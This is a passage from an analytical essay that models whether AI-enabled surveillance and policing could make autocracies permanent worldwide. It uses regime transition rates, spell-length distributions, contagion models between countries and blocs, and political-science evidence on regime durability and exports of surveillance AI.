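For the ratchet argument to hold, the reopening rate would have to fall below its historical level of 2.06%. The table shows how many times smaller it would have to become in a world of 200 independent countries. The last column assumes that AI or something else has also made democracies safer.

| Claim | If backsliding stays at 2.4% | If backsliding falls to 0.5% |
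|---|---|---|
| 99% of countries autocratic on average | 84 times smaller | 410 times smaller |
| All autocratic at least half the time | 245 times smaller | 1,200 times smaller |
| 90% chance of an unbroken thousand years | 39,000 times smaller | 39,000 times smaller |

A much smaller effect could still change the world a great deal. If AI halved the reopening rate and left backsliding at 2.4%, the long-run autocratic share would rise from 54% to 70%. A tenfold cut would raise it to 92%. For the countries that became independent after 1950, whose autocracies were already durable and whose democracies were fragile, a twelvefold cut would have been enough to bring the share to 99%. Evidence that AI makes autocracies a few times more durable would therefore justify serious worry about the balance between regimes, but an effect of that size would be far too small for total absorption.

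Recent events do not isolate the effect of AI. Most of the methods that Nord and colleagues describe are old. Soldiers seized power in Burkina Faso and Niger, Kuwait's emir suspended parliament, and 32 of the 44 governments in decline increased their censorship of the media. The survival of the Chinese and Iranian governments after the protests that Anastasopoulos and Lian describe is also weak evidence of AI's effect. At the historical rate, an autocracy has about a 98% chance of not becoming a democracy in any given year. Protest presumably lowers that chance, but two cases are too few to show how much surveillance raised it again.

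Better data could settle part of the question fairly soon. At the 1950–90 rate, about 19 of today's 92 autocracies would reopen in a decade. At half that rate, nine or ten would, and the shortfall would probably be visible. Attributing the shortfall to AI would be harder, because the reopening rate at an income of $2,000 more than doubled between the interwar and postwar periods without AI. Researchers would need to compare regimes that adopted AI policing with similar ones that did not. They would also have to allow for the likelihood that threatened rulers buy the most surveillance, which could make an effective technology look useless.

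The largest reductions in the reopening rate would be almost impossible to verify by counting openings. At 1/84 of the past rate, 92 autocracies would produce about one opening every 45 years, and at a thousandth of it, about one every 530 years. In either case, a decade would most likely pass with no openings. Even if none occurred, it would take about a century to rule out, by the one-in-ten standard, every rate too high to keep the world 99% autocratic on average.

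## Collapse rates that fall with age, differ between regimes or are unknown

The historical rates are averages over regimes of every age and kind. If autocracies become harder to dislodge as they age, or if a few are far more durable than the rest, using an average rate can give a badly wrong estimate of the long-run share of autocracies.

### Spells instead of rates

The share can also be calculated without yearly rates. Call an unbroken period of autocracy in one country an autocratic spell, however many dictators come and go during it. Let A be the average length of these spells and O the average length of the open spells between them. If the length of one spell has no bearing on the next, the fraction of time that a country is autocratic in the long run is:

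A/(A + O).

With constant rates, A is 1/r and O is 1/b, and the formula reduces to the earlier b/(b + r). But it holds for any pattern of spell lengths and depends only on the averages. Suppose nine autocratic spells in ten last 10 years and the tenth lasts 9,910. The average is 1,000 years, the same as with a constant reopening rate of 0.1% a year, so with open spells averaging 200 years, the autocratic share is 83% in both cases.

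But the two worlds would look very different. In the first, most new autocracies are gone in ten years. The rare long spells still make up about 99% of total time under autocracy, so an autocracy picked at random from those existing at a given time would last another 4,900 years or so on average. The median spell, 10 years, is therefore almost useless for estimating the share of the world under autocracy.

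### When every autocracy falls and the share still tends to 100%

The formula has a surprising consequence if the average autocratic spell is infinite. That can happen even if every spell ends.

Suppose an autocracy's yearly chance of reopening is 1/(50 + its age in years). A new autocracy has a 2% chance, a 50-year-old one 1%, and a 950-year-old one 0.1%. The chance that a spell lasts at least t years is then 50/(50 + t), so half of all spells end within 50 years, 95% end within 950, and every spell eventually ends. But the rare, very long spells are long enough to make the average length infinite. If we count only the first T years of each spell, the average is 50 × ln(1 + T/50), which for large T grows by about 115 years with each tenfold increase in T, without limit. The average length of an autocratic spell, A, is therefore infinite, and the autocratic share tends to 100%.

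This is a mild form of MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity". A regime that has lasted 50 years has an even chance of lasting another 100, and one that has lasted 150 has an even chance of lasting another 200. Even if every such regime will eventually fall, a critic who points this out could be wrong about where the world is heading.

The world approaches this limit extremely slowly, however. In the table, every country starts open, and open spells last 200 years on average. In every column, a new autocracy has a 2% chance of reopening in its first year. As before, the rates are illustrations.

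| Years elapsed | Constant 2% | 1/(50 + age) | 1/(50 + 2 × age) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 45% | 64% |
| 10,000 | 20% | 58% | 87% |
| 1 million | 20% | 71% | 99% |

In the middle column, the autocratic share would take about 200 quadrillion years to reach 90%. The last column is more worrying because its collapse rate falls faster, but even there, 200 independent countries would take about 14 million years to reach a 50% chance of all being autocratic at once.

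The average is infinite only if the rate falls quickly enough. A rate of 2/(100 + age) also starts at 2%, but it gives an average spell of only 100 years and a long-run share of 33%. If the rate fell with the square of age, some regimes would never collapse. For example, at a rate of 2% divided by (1 + age/50)², 37% of autocracies would last forever.

The average is also finite if the reopening rate never falls below some minimum. Adding a fixed 0.1% a year to the middle column's rate would cut the average spell to about 130 years and autocracy's long-run share to 39%. Even a minimum of one in a million a year would limit the share to about 70%, compared with more than 99.9% if the rate were constant at one in a million. So for regimes that are fragile when young, a tiny minimum rate leaves far more of the world open than the earlier thresholds suggest.

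### A few permanent regimes among many fragile ones

The ratchet argument does not need every autocracy to be permanent. Suppose 5% of new autocracies never fall, while the other 95% reopen after 50 years on average, and open spells average 200 years. A country that starts out open passes through 20 autocratic spells on average, counting the one that traps it. That takes 20 open spells and 19 autocratic ones that end:

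20 × 200 + 19 × 50 = 4,950 years.

People in such a world would have little warning. After a century, only about 2% of countries would be stuck, and the autocratic share would be close to the 20% that fragile autocracies alone would produce. About 18% of countries would be stuck after a thousand years, and half after about 3,400.

Open societies might also become permanent, and the long-run outcome depends heavily on how many do. If each new autocracy has a chance p of never falling and each new open society has a chance q, a country that has just become autocratic has a p/(p + q − pq) chance of ending up permanently autocratic. With p at 5%, that chance is 51% if q is also 5%, but only about 10% if q is 50%.

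Svolik (2008), in *Authoritarian Reversals and Democratic Consolidation*, estimated a mixture of this kind for democracies. Statisticians use similar models for patients who may have been cured and for released prisoners who may never reoffend. In Svolik's version, some democracies survive because they are consolidated and face no risk of reverting to autocracy, while others remain at risk and survive because of favorable circumstances. He found that a country's level of development, its type of executive and the kind of autocracy it had before affect whether its democracy consolidates, but only recessions affect how soon an unconsolidated democracy falls.

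Svolik concluded that many existing democracies were consolidated, and that earlier studies had greatly underestimated the risk of collapse for young democracies and overestimated it for old ones. Suppose, for example, that half of all new democracies are safe and the other half face a 5% risk each year. The average risk is 2.5% in the first year. Forty years later, most of the fragile democracies have fallen and the average risk among the survivors is about 0.6%, although no country has become safer. A single rate fitted to the whole record would therefore be too low at the start and too high at the end.

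"Consolidated" here means that a few decades of data show no sign of remaining risk, not that the democracy is permanent. Svolik later narrowed the claim. His *Which Democracies Will Last?* (2014) separates military coups from takeovers by incumbent leaders, and looks for an age at which a democracy's risk drops sharply and stays low. He found that new democracies do consolidate against coups, but not against takeovers by incumbents. This weakens the case for a large q, since an elected leader who replaces officials with loyal AI is an incumbent.

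### Do autocracies harden with age?

The same sorting makes it hard to tell whether autocracies become more stable with age. If the fragile ones collapse early, the collapse rate will drop with age even if no individual regime has become more stable.

Some kinds of autocracy collapse more often than others. Levitsky and Way's *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability* (2022) compares regimes born of violent social revolution, such as those in China, Cuba and Iran, with all other autocracies since 1900. About 71% of the revolutionary regimes survived for thirty years or more, against 19% of the others, which is equivalent to constant collapse rates of about 1.1% and 5.4% a year. Only about one new autocracy in 20 was revolutionary. But if both rates were constant, four in five of the autocracies that reached the age of 100 would be revolutionary, and the average collapse rate among the survivors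 would have fallen from 5.2% to 1.9% even though no regime had become less likely to collapse.

The gap between revolutionary regimes and other autocracies rests partly on a few famous cases. In *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability*, Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues (2020) repeated their analysis without the longest-lived revolutionary regimes. When they left out only Mexico, the estimated risk of breakdown for revolutionary regimes was 29% of that for other autocracies. When they also left out the Soviet Union, China, Vietnam, Cuba and Algeria, it was 47%, and once they allowed for the type of regime as well, chance could explain the remaining difference. In their main data too, military regimes were more fragile than monarchies, with about 11 times the yearly risk of breakdown at similar wealth, growth and size.

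Better evidence that autocracies grow more durable with age comes from those that hold multiparty elections. Bernhard, Edgell and Lindberg (2019), in *Institutionalising electoral uncertainty and authoritarian regime survival*, studied 262 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. Where elections were competitive, the first three substantially raised the chance of democratization, which then fell. They argue that a regime's repeated victories persuade citizens to join the winning side and the opposition to settle for favours. Some of the fall could also reflect which regimes remained, since few stayed competitive beyond the first few elections and those that did may have been sturdier from the start.

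A regime's age can depend on how researchers define a regime. Geddes and colleagues treat Iran's monarchy from 1925 to 1979 as a single regime that lasted 54 years. The dataset behind *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* divides the same period into three regimes, with new ones starting after the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953.

Research on whole states, which usually outlive their regimes, points in several directions:

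- Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* describes an analysis of 324 premodern states over five millennia, led by Marten Scheffer. The risk that a state would end rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off.
- *The Age of the State and Sociopolitical Destabilization* reports the opposite for unrest, with older states less likely to be destabilized, though it calls its results preliminary.
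- *Cliophysics*, a study of African polities, found that in some countries the failure rate is high at first, then flat, and then rises again as governments lose legitimacy.

Wilson (2019) concludes in *Time and Regime Change*, a review of the field, that the risk of failure varies over time and by type of regime. Nobody has found a single curve that fits all regimes. For the average autocratic spell to be infinite, the reopening rate would have to keep falling for as long as regimes last. A rate that levelled off after two centuries, as it did for Scheffer's premodern states, would give a finite average, and one that eventually rose would give a shorter average still. These records give some support to the idea that regimes harden in their first few decades, but very little to the idea that they keep hardening indefinitely. The records may not apply to a regime staffed by machines, because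 some causes of decline, such as corrupt officials and heirs who lose interest, are human.

### One unknown rate, or many different ones

A forecaster might give even odds to a reopening rate of zero and one of 0.1%. That could mean at least three things, which lead to different outcomes. The table uses a backsliding rate of 0.5%.

| What the even odds describe | Long-run autocratic share |
|---|---|
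| One rate applies to every autocracy, but nobody knows which | Either 83% or 100%; the average forecast is 92% |
| Half of all countries always have one rate and half the other | 92% |
| Each new autocracy is equally likely to have either rate | 100% |

In the first row, 92% is a fair summary of the forecaster's uncertainty, but neither possible world would have that share of autocracies. Either 17% of countries would be open or none would, so it would be a mistake to plan for 8%. In the last row, every country eventually draws a permanent autocracy, after 1,400 years on average if it starts out open.

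The middle column of the earlier table can be ambiguous in the same way. The survival curve 50/(50 + t) describes autocracies whose collapse rates fall with age. It also describes autocracies with constant collapse rates, if those rates follow an exponential distribution with an average of 2%, so that most are low and a few are high. If each new autocracy draws its own rate, the autocratic share slowly approaches 100%. If all autocracies share one rate drawn from that distribution, the expected share is about 34% and stays there. Someone watching a single autocracy could not tell these cases apart, because its chance of surviving to any given age is the same in all of them.

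Averaging the two rates before calculating the probability is even riskier. In a fully autocratic world of 200 countries, the chance of a thousand years without a reopening is 100% if the rate is zero and almost zero if it is 0.1%. The forecaster, who considers the two rates equally likely, should therefore answer 50%, but using the average rate of 0.05% would give almost zero.

A forecaster's estimate of the chance of a reopening can also fall with time when nothing about the regimes has changed. If the forecaster assumes that all regimes share one annual rate and starts with even odds that it is zero or 0.1%, 1,000 country-years without a reopening would raise the probability that it is zero to 73%. The estimated chance of a reopening in the next country-year would fall from 0.05% to 0.027%. A single reopening would rule out a rate of zero.

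### How little a clean record can prove

It is much harder to show that the rate is low enough for total absorption than to rule out a rate of 0.1%. If observers see no reopenings in n country-years, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n, assuming it is constant. This is because the chance of seeing none at a rate r is (1 − r)^n, which falls to 5% when nr is about 3. The highest rate at which total absorption would occur half the time is one per 58,000 country-years. Confirming that the rate is no higher would take some 173,000 country-years with no reopenings, which today's 92 autocracies would need almost 1,900 years to accumulate. If one reopening occurred, the requirement would rise to about 273,000 country-years.

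The autocracies that Lachapelle and colleagues tracked from 1900 to 2015 add up to 5,723 country-years, about a thirtieth of what is needed, and 300 of those regimes broke down. Tracking 200 AI-enforced autocracies for a century would supply 20,000 country-years, but none from a regime more than a century old. If they all ran the same AI system, one undiscovered flaw could threaten every one of them, so their records would be much weaker evidence than 200 independent ones.

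Evidence about how regimes fall could shorten the wait. For reopenings that start with an attempt to seize power, the yearly rate is the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and the chance that an open society follows. Attempts are common enough to count. In Lachapelle and colleagues' data, autocracies faced at least one coup attempt in 5.8% of country-years, and the risk was about 43% lower for revolutionary regimes. Suppose attempts of all kinds occurred in 5% of country-years and one success in five led to an open society, which is roughly the highest share consistent with the record of forced collapses. Reopenings by this route would then stay below one per 58,000 country-years only if no more than one attempt in 580 succeeded. Observers would need to see about 1,740 attempts fail in a row to be confident of that, which would take some 35,000 country-years instead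 of 173,000.

A regime, or a foreign laboratory with a copy of its software, could get results sooner by putting the AI through 1,740 staged coups. The results would be useful only if the AI could not tell a staged coup from a real one and the staged coups covered the kinds of plot that people would actually try.

Researchers could also check whether autocracy's usual weaknesses remain. Levitsky and Way trace the durability of revolutionary regimes to a united elite, which protects against defections; a strong and loyal security force, which protects against coups; and the destruction of rival organizations, which protects against mass protest. Kailitz and Stockemer (2015) say that an autocrat's usual tools can backfire: favours can strengthen a potential challenger, and a security force able to crush the opposition can also turn on the ruler. That second danger would persist in a state with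 autonomous weapons if a security chief could redirect them. Inspectors might be able to check for this without waiting centuries to see whether the regime collapses.

Calm alone is weak evidence of stability. *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability in a Model for the Collapse of Historical States* (Lawson and Oak, 2014) presents a mathematical model of factions that can accept the status quo or rebel. In the model, a state is least stable when its leaders are at the height of their power. A little discontent is usually harmless but can bring sudden collapse once political inequality has built up. Lawson and Oak lacked precise data and tested only how sensitive the model was to its assumptions, so the result is a reason for caution more than a finding about real states.

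Surviving a crisis is better evidence, but only about that kind of crisis. In June 1941, as the German army advanced through the Soviet Union, Stalin withdrew to his dacha. According to one account, he seemed to expect arrest when Politburo members came to see him. They left him in charge, and the regime lasted another fifty years. Its survival was strong evidence that it could withstand invasion and military disaster, but hardly any evidence about whether it could withstand reform by its own leader, which is how it ended.

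## How regimes that topple or convert one another change the mix

The thresholds for 200 countries rest on the assumption that events in one country do not change the odds in the others. But regimes invade their neighbours, prop up friendly governments, sell them surveillance equipment and set examples that people abroad copy. Some of this influence would make total absorption much more common without changing the average share of autocracies. Other kinds would raise or lower that average.

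### Autocracies that wear down the remaining open societies

The simplest change to the two-rate model makes open societies less safe as autocracies multiply, perhaps because autocracies fund coups or interfere in elections abroad. Let x be the autocratic share, and let each open society's backsliding rate be b + kx, where k is the extra yearly risk it would face if every other country were autocratic. The share then changes at the yearly rate:

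dx/dt = (1 − x)(b + kx) − rx.

If b = 0.5%, r = 0.1% and k = 2%, again as an illustration, the flows in and out of autocracy balance when x, the autocratic share of countries, is about 96%. Without the extra risk (k = 0), they balance at 83%. Among 200 countries, the extra risk reduces the number of open societies from 33 to eight, and the average time each one lasts from 200 years to about 40.

An open society in an almost wholly autocratic world now faces a yearly risk of nearly 2.5%, which makes the conditions for two of the earlier claims about five times easier to meet. Autocracies could reopen as often as once per 4,000 country-years, instead of once per 20,000, and still average 99% of countries. For total absorption half the time, the limit rises from one reopening per 58,000 country-years to one per 11,500. The limit for an unbroken thousand years stays the same because it does not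 depend on backsliding.

Absorption would also come sooner. If autocracies never reopened and 100 of 200 countries were open at the start, the last open society would fall after about 230 years on average, instead of a little over a thousand.

Feedback in this form does not create a tipping point. The autocratic share rises when no country is autocratic, because b is above zero, and falls when every country is, because r is above zero. Between those extremes, dx/dt is a downward-curving parabola that crosses zero only once, so the share moves toward 96% from any starting point.

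Two stable mixes are possible only if regimes' influence on one another rises steeply past some threshold. For example, an alliance of open societies might protect its members well until it lost its industrial lead, and badly afterwards. Suppose the backsliding rate is 0.1% while fewer than 60% of countries are autocratic and 2.5% above that, with reopening at 0.1% throughout. A world that starts half autocratic stays near 50%. But if a run of coups pushed the share to 65%, it would keep climbing toward 96% even after the coups stopped. In a world with a finite number of countries, chance would eventually push the share across the threshold in either direction, though this could take an extremely long time.

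### Copying in both directions

Open societies can also inspire revolts in autocracies. A model of such two-way influence comes from the study of ants. When ants have two identical food sources, most of them crowd onto one, and after a while the crowd moves to the other. Kirman (1993), in *Ants, Rationality, and Recruitment*, explained this with a simple random process in which ants recruit one another and occasionally switch by themselves. The swings are part of the process's long-run behaviour and need no outside trigger.

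The model can also use five blocs instead of ants, each made up of a great power and its dependants, which change regime together. Each year, an open bloc has a 0.5% chance of backsliding by itself, and an autocratic bloc has a 0.1% chance of reopening by itself. Every bloc of the other type adds 1 percentage point to a bloc's yearly chance of converting. A lone open bloc facing four autocratic ones therefore has a 4.5% chance of becoming autocratic each year, and a lone autocratic bloc facing four open ones has a 4.1% chance of opening.

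The average autocratic share is still 83%. In any pair of unlike blocs, each is as likely to convert the other, so the conversions cancel out on average. But the blocs agree much more often than independent ones would. Hisakado and Mori (2014), in *Information cascade, Kirman's ant colony model, and kinetic Ising model*, identify the formula that Kirman's model follows as the beta-binomial distribution. For five blocs, it gives the chance that all are autocratic as a product of five fractions, with the rates in percent:

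0.5/0.6 × 1.5/1.6 × 2.5/2.6 × 3.5/3.6 × 4.5/4.6 = 71%.

The chance that all five blocs are autocratic is the product of five fractions. From each fraction to the next, the numerator and denominator both increase by the conversion rate. If the blocs were independent, every fraction would be 0.5/0.6, and the product would be 40%. With conversion, all five blocs are open 7% of the time, compared with about 0.01% if they were independent.

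The 83% now averages over very long swings. Once all five blocs are autocratic, the first reopening takes 200 years on average. The next change is about as likely to be a second bloc opening as the first one returning to autocracy. About 15% of these openings spread to all five blocs before autocracy takes over again, so the world passes from wholly autocratic to wholly open about once every 1,800 years. After several centuries of total autocracy, people could easily conclude that it was permanent.

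Faster copying would not make the autocratic periods last forever. If copying were almost instantaneous, the blocs would behave like one country with the original two rates, autocratic for 1,000 years on average and then open for 200. Some bloc would still open every 200 years on average, and one in five of these openings would spread to all the others. With 200 countries, openings would occur every five years, but only one in 200 would spread, so autocratic periods would still average 1,000 years. *Schrödinger's ants* (2020) derives a matching result for Kirman's model, in which ants recruit one another to food sources. When the ants mostly visit one source at a time, the time between switches depends on how often they switch spontaneously, not on how strongly they recruit.

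If two hundred countries copied one another this quickly, they could therefore stay autocratic, apart from brief local openings, for about as long as a single world regime with the same reopening rate. The ratchet argument discussed earlier required regimes far more durable than a world government would have to be, and copying could remove most of that difference.

But such swings become less likely as the number of countries grows. Suppose 200 countries all influence one another equally, and the others together still convert a lone open society at a rate of 4% a year. Each country then has little influence on any other, and the autocratic share stays between about 76% and 91% most of the time. For the whole world to swing as the five blocs do, each country would need to convert any given country of the other type at a rate above about 0.5% a year, and a lone open society would then last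 only about a year.

Physicists studying this kind of model have found the same dependence on size. *The noisy voter model on complex networks* (2016) reports that the crowd swings from side to side only when spontaneous switching is below a critical level, which shrinks toward zero as the number of agents grows. But *Herding and idiosyncratic choices* (2018) finds that the swings can survive in very large populations if each agent responds nonlinearly to a group of neighbours instead of copying one at a time. The way agents influence one another therefore matters as well as the strength of that influence.

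Influence is unlikely to be exactly equal in both directions. The table uses the same five blocs with their own rates and changes only the yearly chance that one bloc converts another.

| Autocracies convert at | Open societies convert at | Average autocratic share | All five autocratic | All five open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 83% | 40% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 1% | 83% | 71% | 7% |
| 2% | 1% | 96% | 91% | 0.9% |
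| 1% | 2% | 40% | 30% | 43% |

In the last row, autocracies still reopen by themselves only a fifth as often as open societies backslide. Yet the world is mostly open, because open societies are twice as good at converting their rivals. A critic of the ratchet argument could accept that AI-enforced autocracies almost never fall from within and still expect a large open share, if open societies remained the stronger influence. But even then, all five blocs would sometimes be autocratic at the same time, and with no open society left to convert them, the wait for the first to reopen would still average 200 years.

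### Rare shocks and lasting hegemonies

Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, offers a way to work out which of two self-reinforcing conditions a world would spend more time in. In his model, people repeatedly play a game in which they do best by coordinating, as drivers do when they all keep to the same side of the road. Each player responds to incomplete information about what others did before, and occasionally makes a mistake. When mistakes are very rare, the players typically follow one convention almost all the time. Young calls that convention stochastically stable.

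The method depends on how many mistakes it takes to dislodge each convention. Suppose it takes three separate shocks in the same year to break up a wholly autocratic world, but only two to break up a wholly open one. Each shock has the same chance of happening in a given year, and each breakup moves the world directly to the other state.

| Yearly chance of each shock | Share of time autocratic | Average wait to leave autocracy | Average wait to leave openness |
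|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 1,000 years | 100 years |
| 1% | 99% | 1 million years | 10,000 years |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 1 billion years | 1 million years |

In the two-rate model, a technology that made both kinds of regime ten times more durable would leave the long-run share of each unchanged. When regimes can topple or convert one another, making shocks ten times rarer for everyone pushes the world toward whichever condition, openness or autocracy, takes more shocks to break. That could just as well be openness, so defenders of the ratchet would have to show that an autocratic world takes more shocks to break than an open one.

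The model's long run may also be too far off to matter to anyone alive. In the bottom row, a world that started open would stay open for a million years on average, even though autocracy would eventually prevail 99.9% of the time. Escape from autocracy would also be much quicker if the shocks could arrive one after another instead of all at once. With a 1% yearly chance of each shock, three in sequence would take about 300 years in total, compared with a million years for all three to coincide. If one region could open and stay open while the next one wavered, an autocratic world would be far less durable than in the table.

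In Levine and Modica's *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State*, societies change through fighting rather than from a wish to match one another, as Young's players do, and the more powerful societies have an advantage. When outsiders have little influence on the contest, societies tend toward hegemony, in which one dominates the rest. In a simple example where institutions differ in how exclusive they are, the hegemonies extract too much from their people, with inefficiently high taxes and officials' pay, and low welfare.

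This gives the ratchet argument a mechanism for spreading autocracy that does not depend on local accidents. It also suggests that the spread could end in one ruling society instead of 200 separate autocracies. The result depends on outsiders having little influence, a condition that a global hegemony would meet because no foreign powers would remain.

In the model, however, competition favours powerful societies whether or not they are autocratic, so it could favour open societies if AI made them stronger, as Amodei hopes it will. The hegemonies are also temporary. Levine and Modica predict that a hegemony is most likely to fall to fanatical bands that maximize power and ignore the incentives that constrain ordinary societies. Such rulers would be unlikely to hold elections, so this is a reason to expect collapse more than a return to an open society.

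### One flaw in many regimes

A single event can hit many regimes even if they don't influence one another. Autocracies that bought their police and military AI from the same supplier might all share an undiscovered defect. Critics of the ratchet might cite this in their favor, since one failure could open dozens of countries at once. The strength of that argument depends on whether the shared risk adds to each regime's separate risks or replaces them.

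Suppose first that a shared risk of reopening replaces the separate risks that individual autocracies face. If the average rate stays the same, total absorption becomes more common and lasts longer. In one world, each of 200 autocracies has its own 0.01% yearly chance of reopening. In another, the only risk is a shared flaw with a 0.01% yearly chance of opening all of them together. With a 0.5% yearly backsliding rate, autocracies make up 98% of countries on average in both worlds. But the world is wholly autocratic only 2% of the time if the risks are separate, compared with 89% if the risk is shared. A fully autocratic period has about a one in 500 million chance of lasting a thousand years with separate risks, and a 90% chance with a shared one.

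If the flaw is an extra danger, it does support the critics' argument. If a shared failure had a 0.1% chance each year of turning all the regimes into open societies, regimes that would otherwise never fall would last 1,000 years on average. But backsliding would then start again among the newly open societies.

If a flaw in shared AI systems let an intruder command every country's police and army, the intruder might replace 200 autocracies with one instead of opening them. Open societies that relied on the same systems would be exposed too, so the flaw could increase backsliding as easily as reopening.

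Eastern Europe in 1989 is the clearest precedent for a shared failure, because its regimes all depended on Soviet support and fell together when Moscow withdrew it. Soviet-led forces had intervened in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, and fear of another intervention was generally enough to deter reform, according to *Diffusion and the International Context of Democratization* (Gleditsch and Ward, 2006). Once Gorbachev let the satellite states go their own way, early changes in Poland and Hungary encouraged others in East Germany and Czechoslovakia.

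### How strongly regimes have influenced their neighbours

Countries tend to have the same type of regime as their neighbours. Gleditsch and Ward report that since 1815, a randomly chosen country has had about a 75% chance of being a democracy if most of its neighbours were democracies, and a 14% chance if most were not. But neighbours also tend to be similarly rich or poor, so this pattern alone does not prove that they influence one another's regimes. Gleditsch and Ward therefore estimated a two-state Markov model in which a country's rates of switching between democracy and autocracy depend on its wealth, on war, and on the share of democracies within 500 kilometres.

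For a typical autocracy between 1875 and 1998, the yearly chance of becoming a democracy was well below 1.5% when few of its neighbours were democracies. The chance rose steeply once more than half of them were democracies, and exceeded 10% when more than three-quarters were. A recent transition in a neighbouring country raised it further. The estimates also imply that democracies break down less often among democratic neighbours, although a sentence in the article reporting them states the opposite.

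A curve this steep could give a region two stable mixes. If democracies backslid at the 1950–90 rate of 2.4% a year, a region whose autocracies reopened at 1.5% a year would settle at about 62% autocratic, which would keep democratic neighbours scarce. If autocracies reopened at 10% a year, the region would settle at about 19% autocratic, which would keep them plentiful. This calculation is rough because it treats every country in a region as having the same neighbours, but it shows that a threshold effect is plausible on historical evidence.

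AI could remove the more open of the two mixes by making autocracies less likely to reopen. For a region to stay three-quarters open, its reopening rate has to be at least three times its backsliding rate. If AI cut the reopening rate from 10% to 1% a year, backsliding would have to stay below about 0.33% a year. Otherwise the region would slide toward the autocratic mix, which would weaken reformers in neighboring countries.

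Leeson and Dean (2009), in *The Democratic Domino Theory*, found much weaker effects. They measured how far four-year changes in democracy scores spread across borders, using data on more than 130 countries between 1850 and 2000. Countries took on about 11% of the average change among their neighbours, and often 5% or less after controlling for worldwide trends and lasting differences between countries.

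In a hypothetical example, the United States falls from 10 to 3 on a democracy scale that runs from −10 to 10. Canada's score would drop by about 0.8 and Mexico's by about 0.3, because Mexico has other neighbours that dilute the effect. If each country in a row responded only to the one before it, an 11% effect would shrink to 1.2% at the second step and 0.13% at the third, too little to bring down regimes across a continent.

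The two results conflict less than they seem to. Leeson and Dean estimate a linear effect of recent changes, including small ones. Gleditsch and Ward ask how the regimes already in place nearby affect a complete change from autocracy to democracy, and the relationship they estimate is nonlinear. A strong effect in regions near a threshold could look weak when averaged over all countries and years. But Leeson and Dean's estimates are a good reason to doubt that one opening or coup usually sets off the next.

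Regimes also influence countries beyond their neighbors. Brinks and Coppedge (2006), in *Diffusion is No Illusion*, find that global trends strongly affect regime change, and that their evidence for diffusion holds up after controlling for the main statistical problems that could mimic it. *Democracy, Development and the International System* finds that the worldwide share of liberal democracies was highest when democratic powers dominated, as they did after the Cold War, and lowest under authoritarian powers such as the Holy Alliance, the league of conservative monarchies formed after Napoleon's defeat. If great powers do shape the worldwide mix, a change of regime in one of them could matter more than changes in twenty small countries.

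### Surveillance as an export

Trade gives autocracies a newer way to strengthen one another. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021 involving AI that governments can use for surveillance, especially facial recognition. China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Among the 100 largest economies, China sold to 83 countries and the United States to 57.

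Autocracies and weak democracies were about 22 percentage points more likely than mature democracies to receive surveillance AI from China, after allowing for China's exports of other advanced technologies. American exports showed no such difference. In autocracies and weak democracies, a large rise in unrest (one standard deviation) was also associated with a 7 to 10 percentage point higher chance of a deal with China that year. Mature democracies showed no similar pattern.

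Countries that bought more cameras during unrest were less likely to democratize later. Only one of 21 heavy importers became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of 23 light importers. Beraja and colleagues stress that the sample is small, and the difference could easily be luck. If the six transitions had been distributed at random among the 44 countries, there would have been about an 11% chance of one or none occurring among the heavy importers. Threatened rulers also restricted elections and bought weapons, so buying cameras may have been more a sign of their determination to stay in power than a reason they succeeded.

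Even if the technology caused the whole difference, it would cut the reopening rate by a factor of four to five. At the historical backsliding rate, that would raise the long-run autocratic share from 54% to about 84%, a major change but far from total absorption.

The results only partly support the idea that the backsliding rate rises with the number of autocracies. Elections deteriorated in autocracies and weak democracies that imported Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, but not in mature democracies that did the same. Elections also deteriorated in autocracies and weak democracies that bought from the United States, although that estimate is less certain. Exports may therefore push weak democracies toward autocracy without affecting mature ones, and the buyer's intentions may matter more than the seller's regime. Using a single value of k for every open society would overstate the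 danger to mature democracies.

Systems supplied by the same country don't necessarily share a flaw. The deals cover many companies and products, and a bug in one city's cameras would not disable prison security in another country. Simultaneous failure would be more likely if many governments came to run their armies and ministries on copies of one AI model.

### Regional blocs as the best fit

Complete independence and a world in which 200 equally connected countries swing together both fit this record badly. For all 200 to swing together, a lone open society would have to face a rate of change of about 100% a year, but even the strongest regional pull that Gleditsch and Ward describe is nearer 10%. In a small region, however, a pull of 10% shared among four neighbours is more than 2% for each, about as large as countries' own historical rates of change. Regions could therefore plausibly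 swing together while the world as a whole did not.

The most realistic of these models therefore has regional groups with their own thresholds, all influenced by a few great powers. Nobody has measured how many independent units that amounts to. If 200 countries behaved like ten blocs, with the members of each bloc always changing together, total absorption would be much easier to reach. If backsliding stayed at 2.4% a year and the blocs started from the historical reopening rate for countries, a twelvefold cut in that rate would make all ten autocratic at once half the time. For 200 independent countries, the same result would take a 245-fold cut. Even with ten blocs, a 90% chance that all of them stayed autocratic for a thousand years would take a cut of about 2,000-fold.

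The historical direction of influence supports the critics more. In Gleditsch and Ward's data, the highest yearly chance that an autocracy would become a democracy was about twice the highest chance of the reverse, as expected for a period in which democracy spread. But during that period the most powerful countries were often democracies, and rulers still needed human soldiers. If AI gave autocracies the stronger influence over other regimes, the five-bloc average would rise from 40% autocratic to 96%, even if regimes fell for domestic reasons as often as before.
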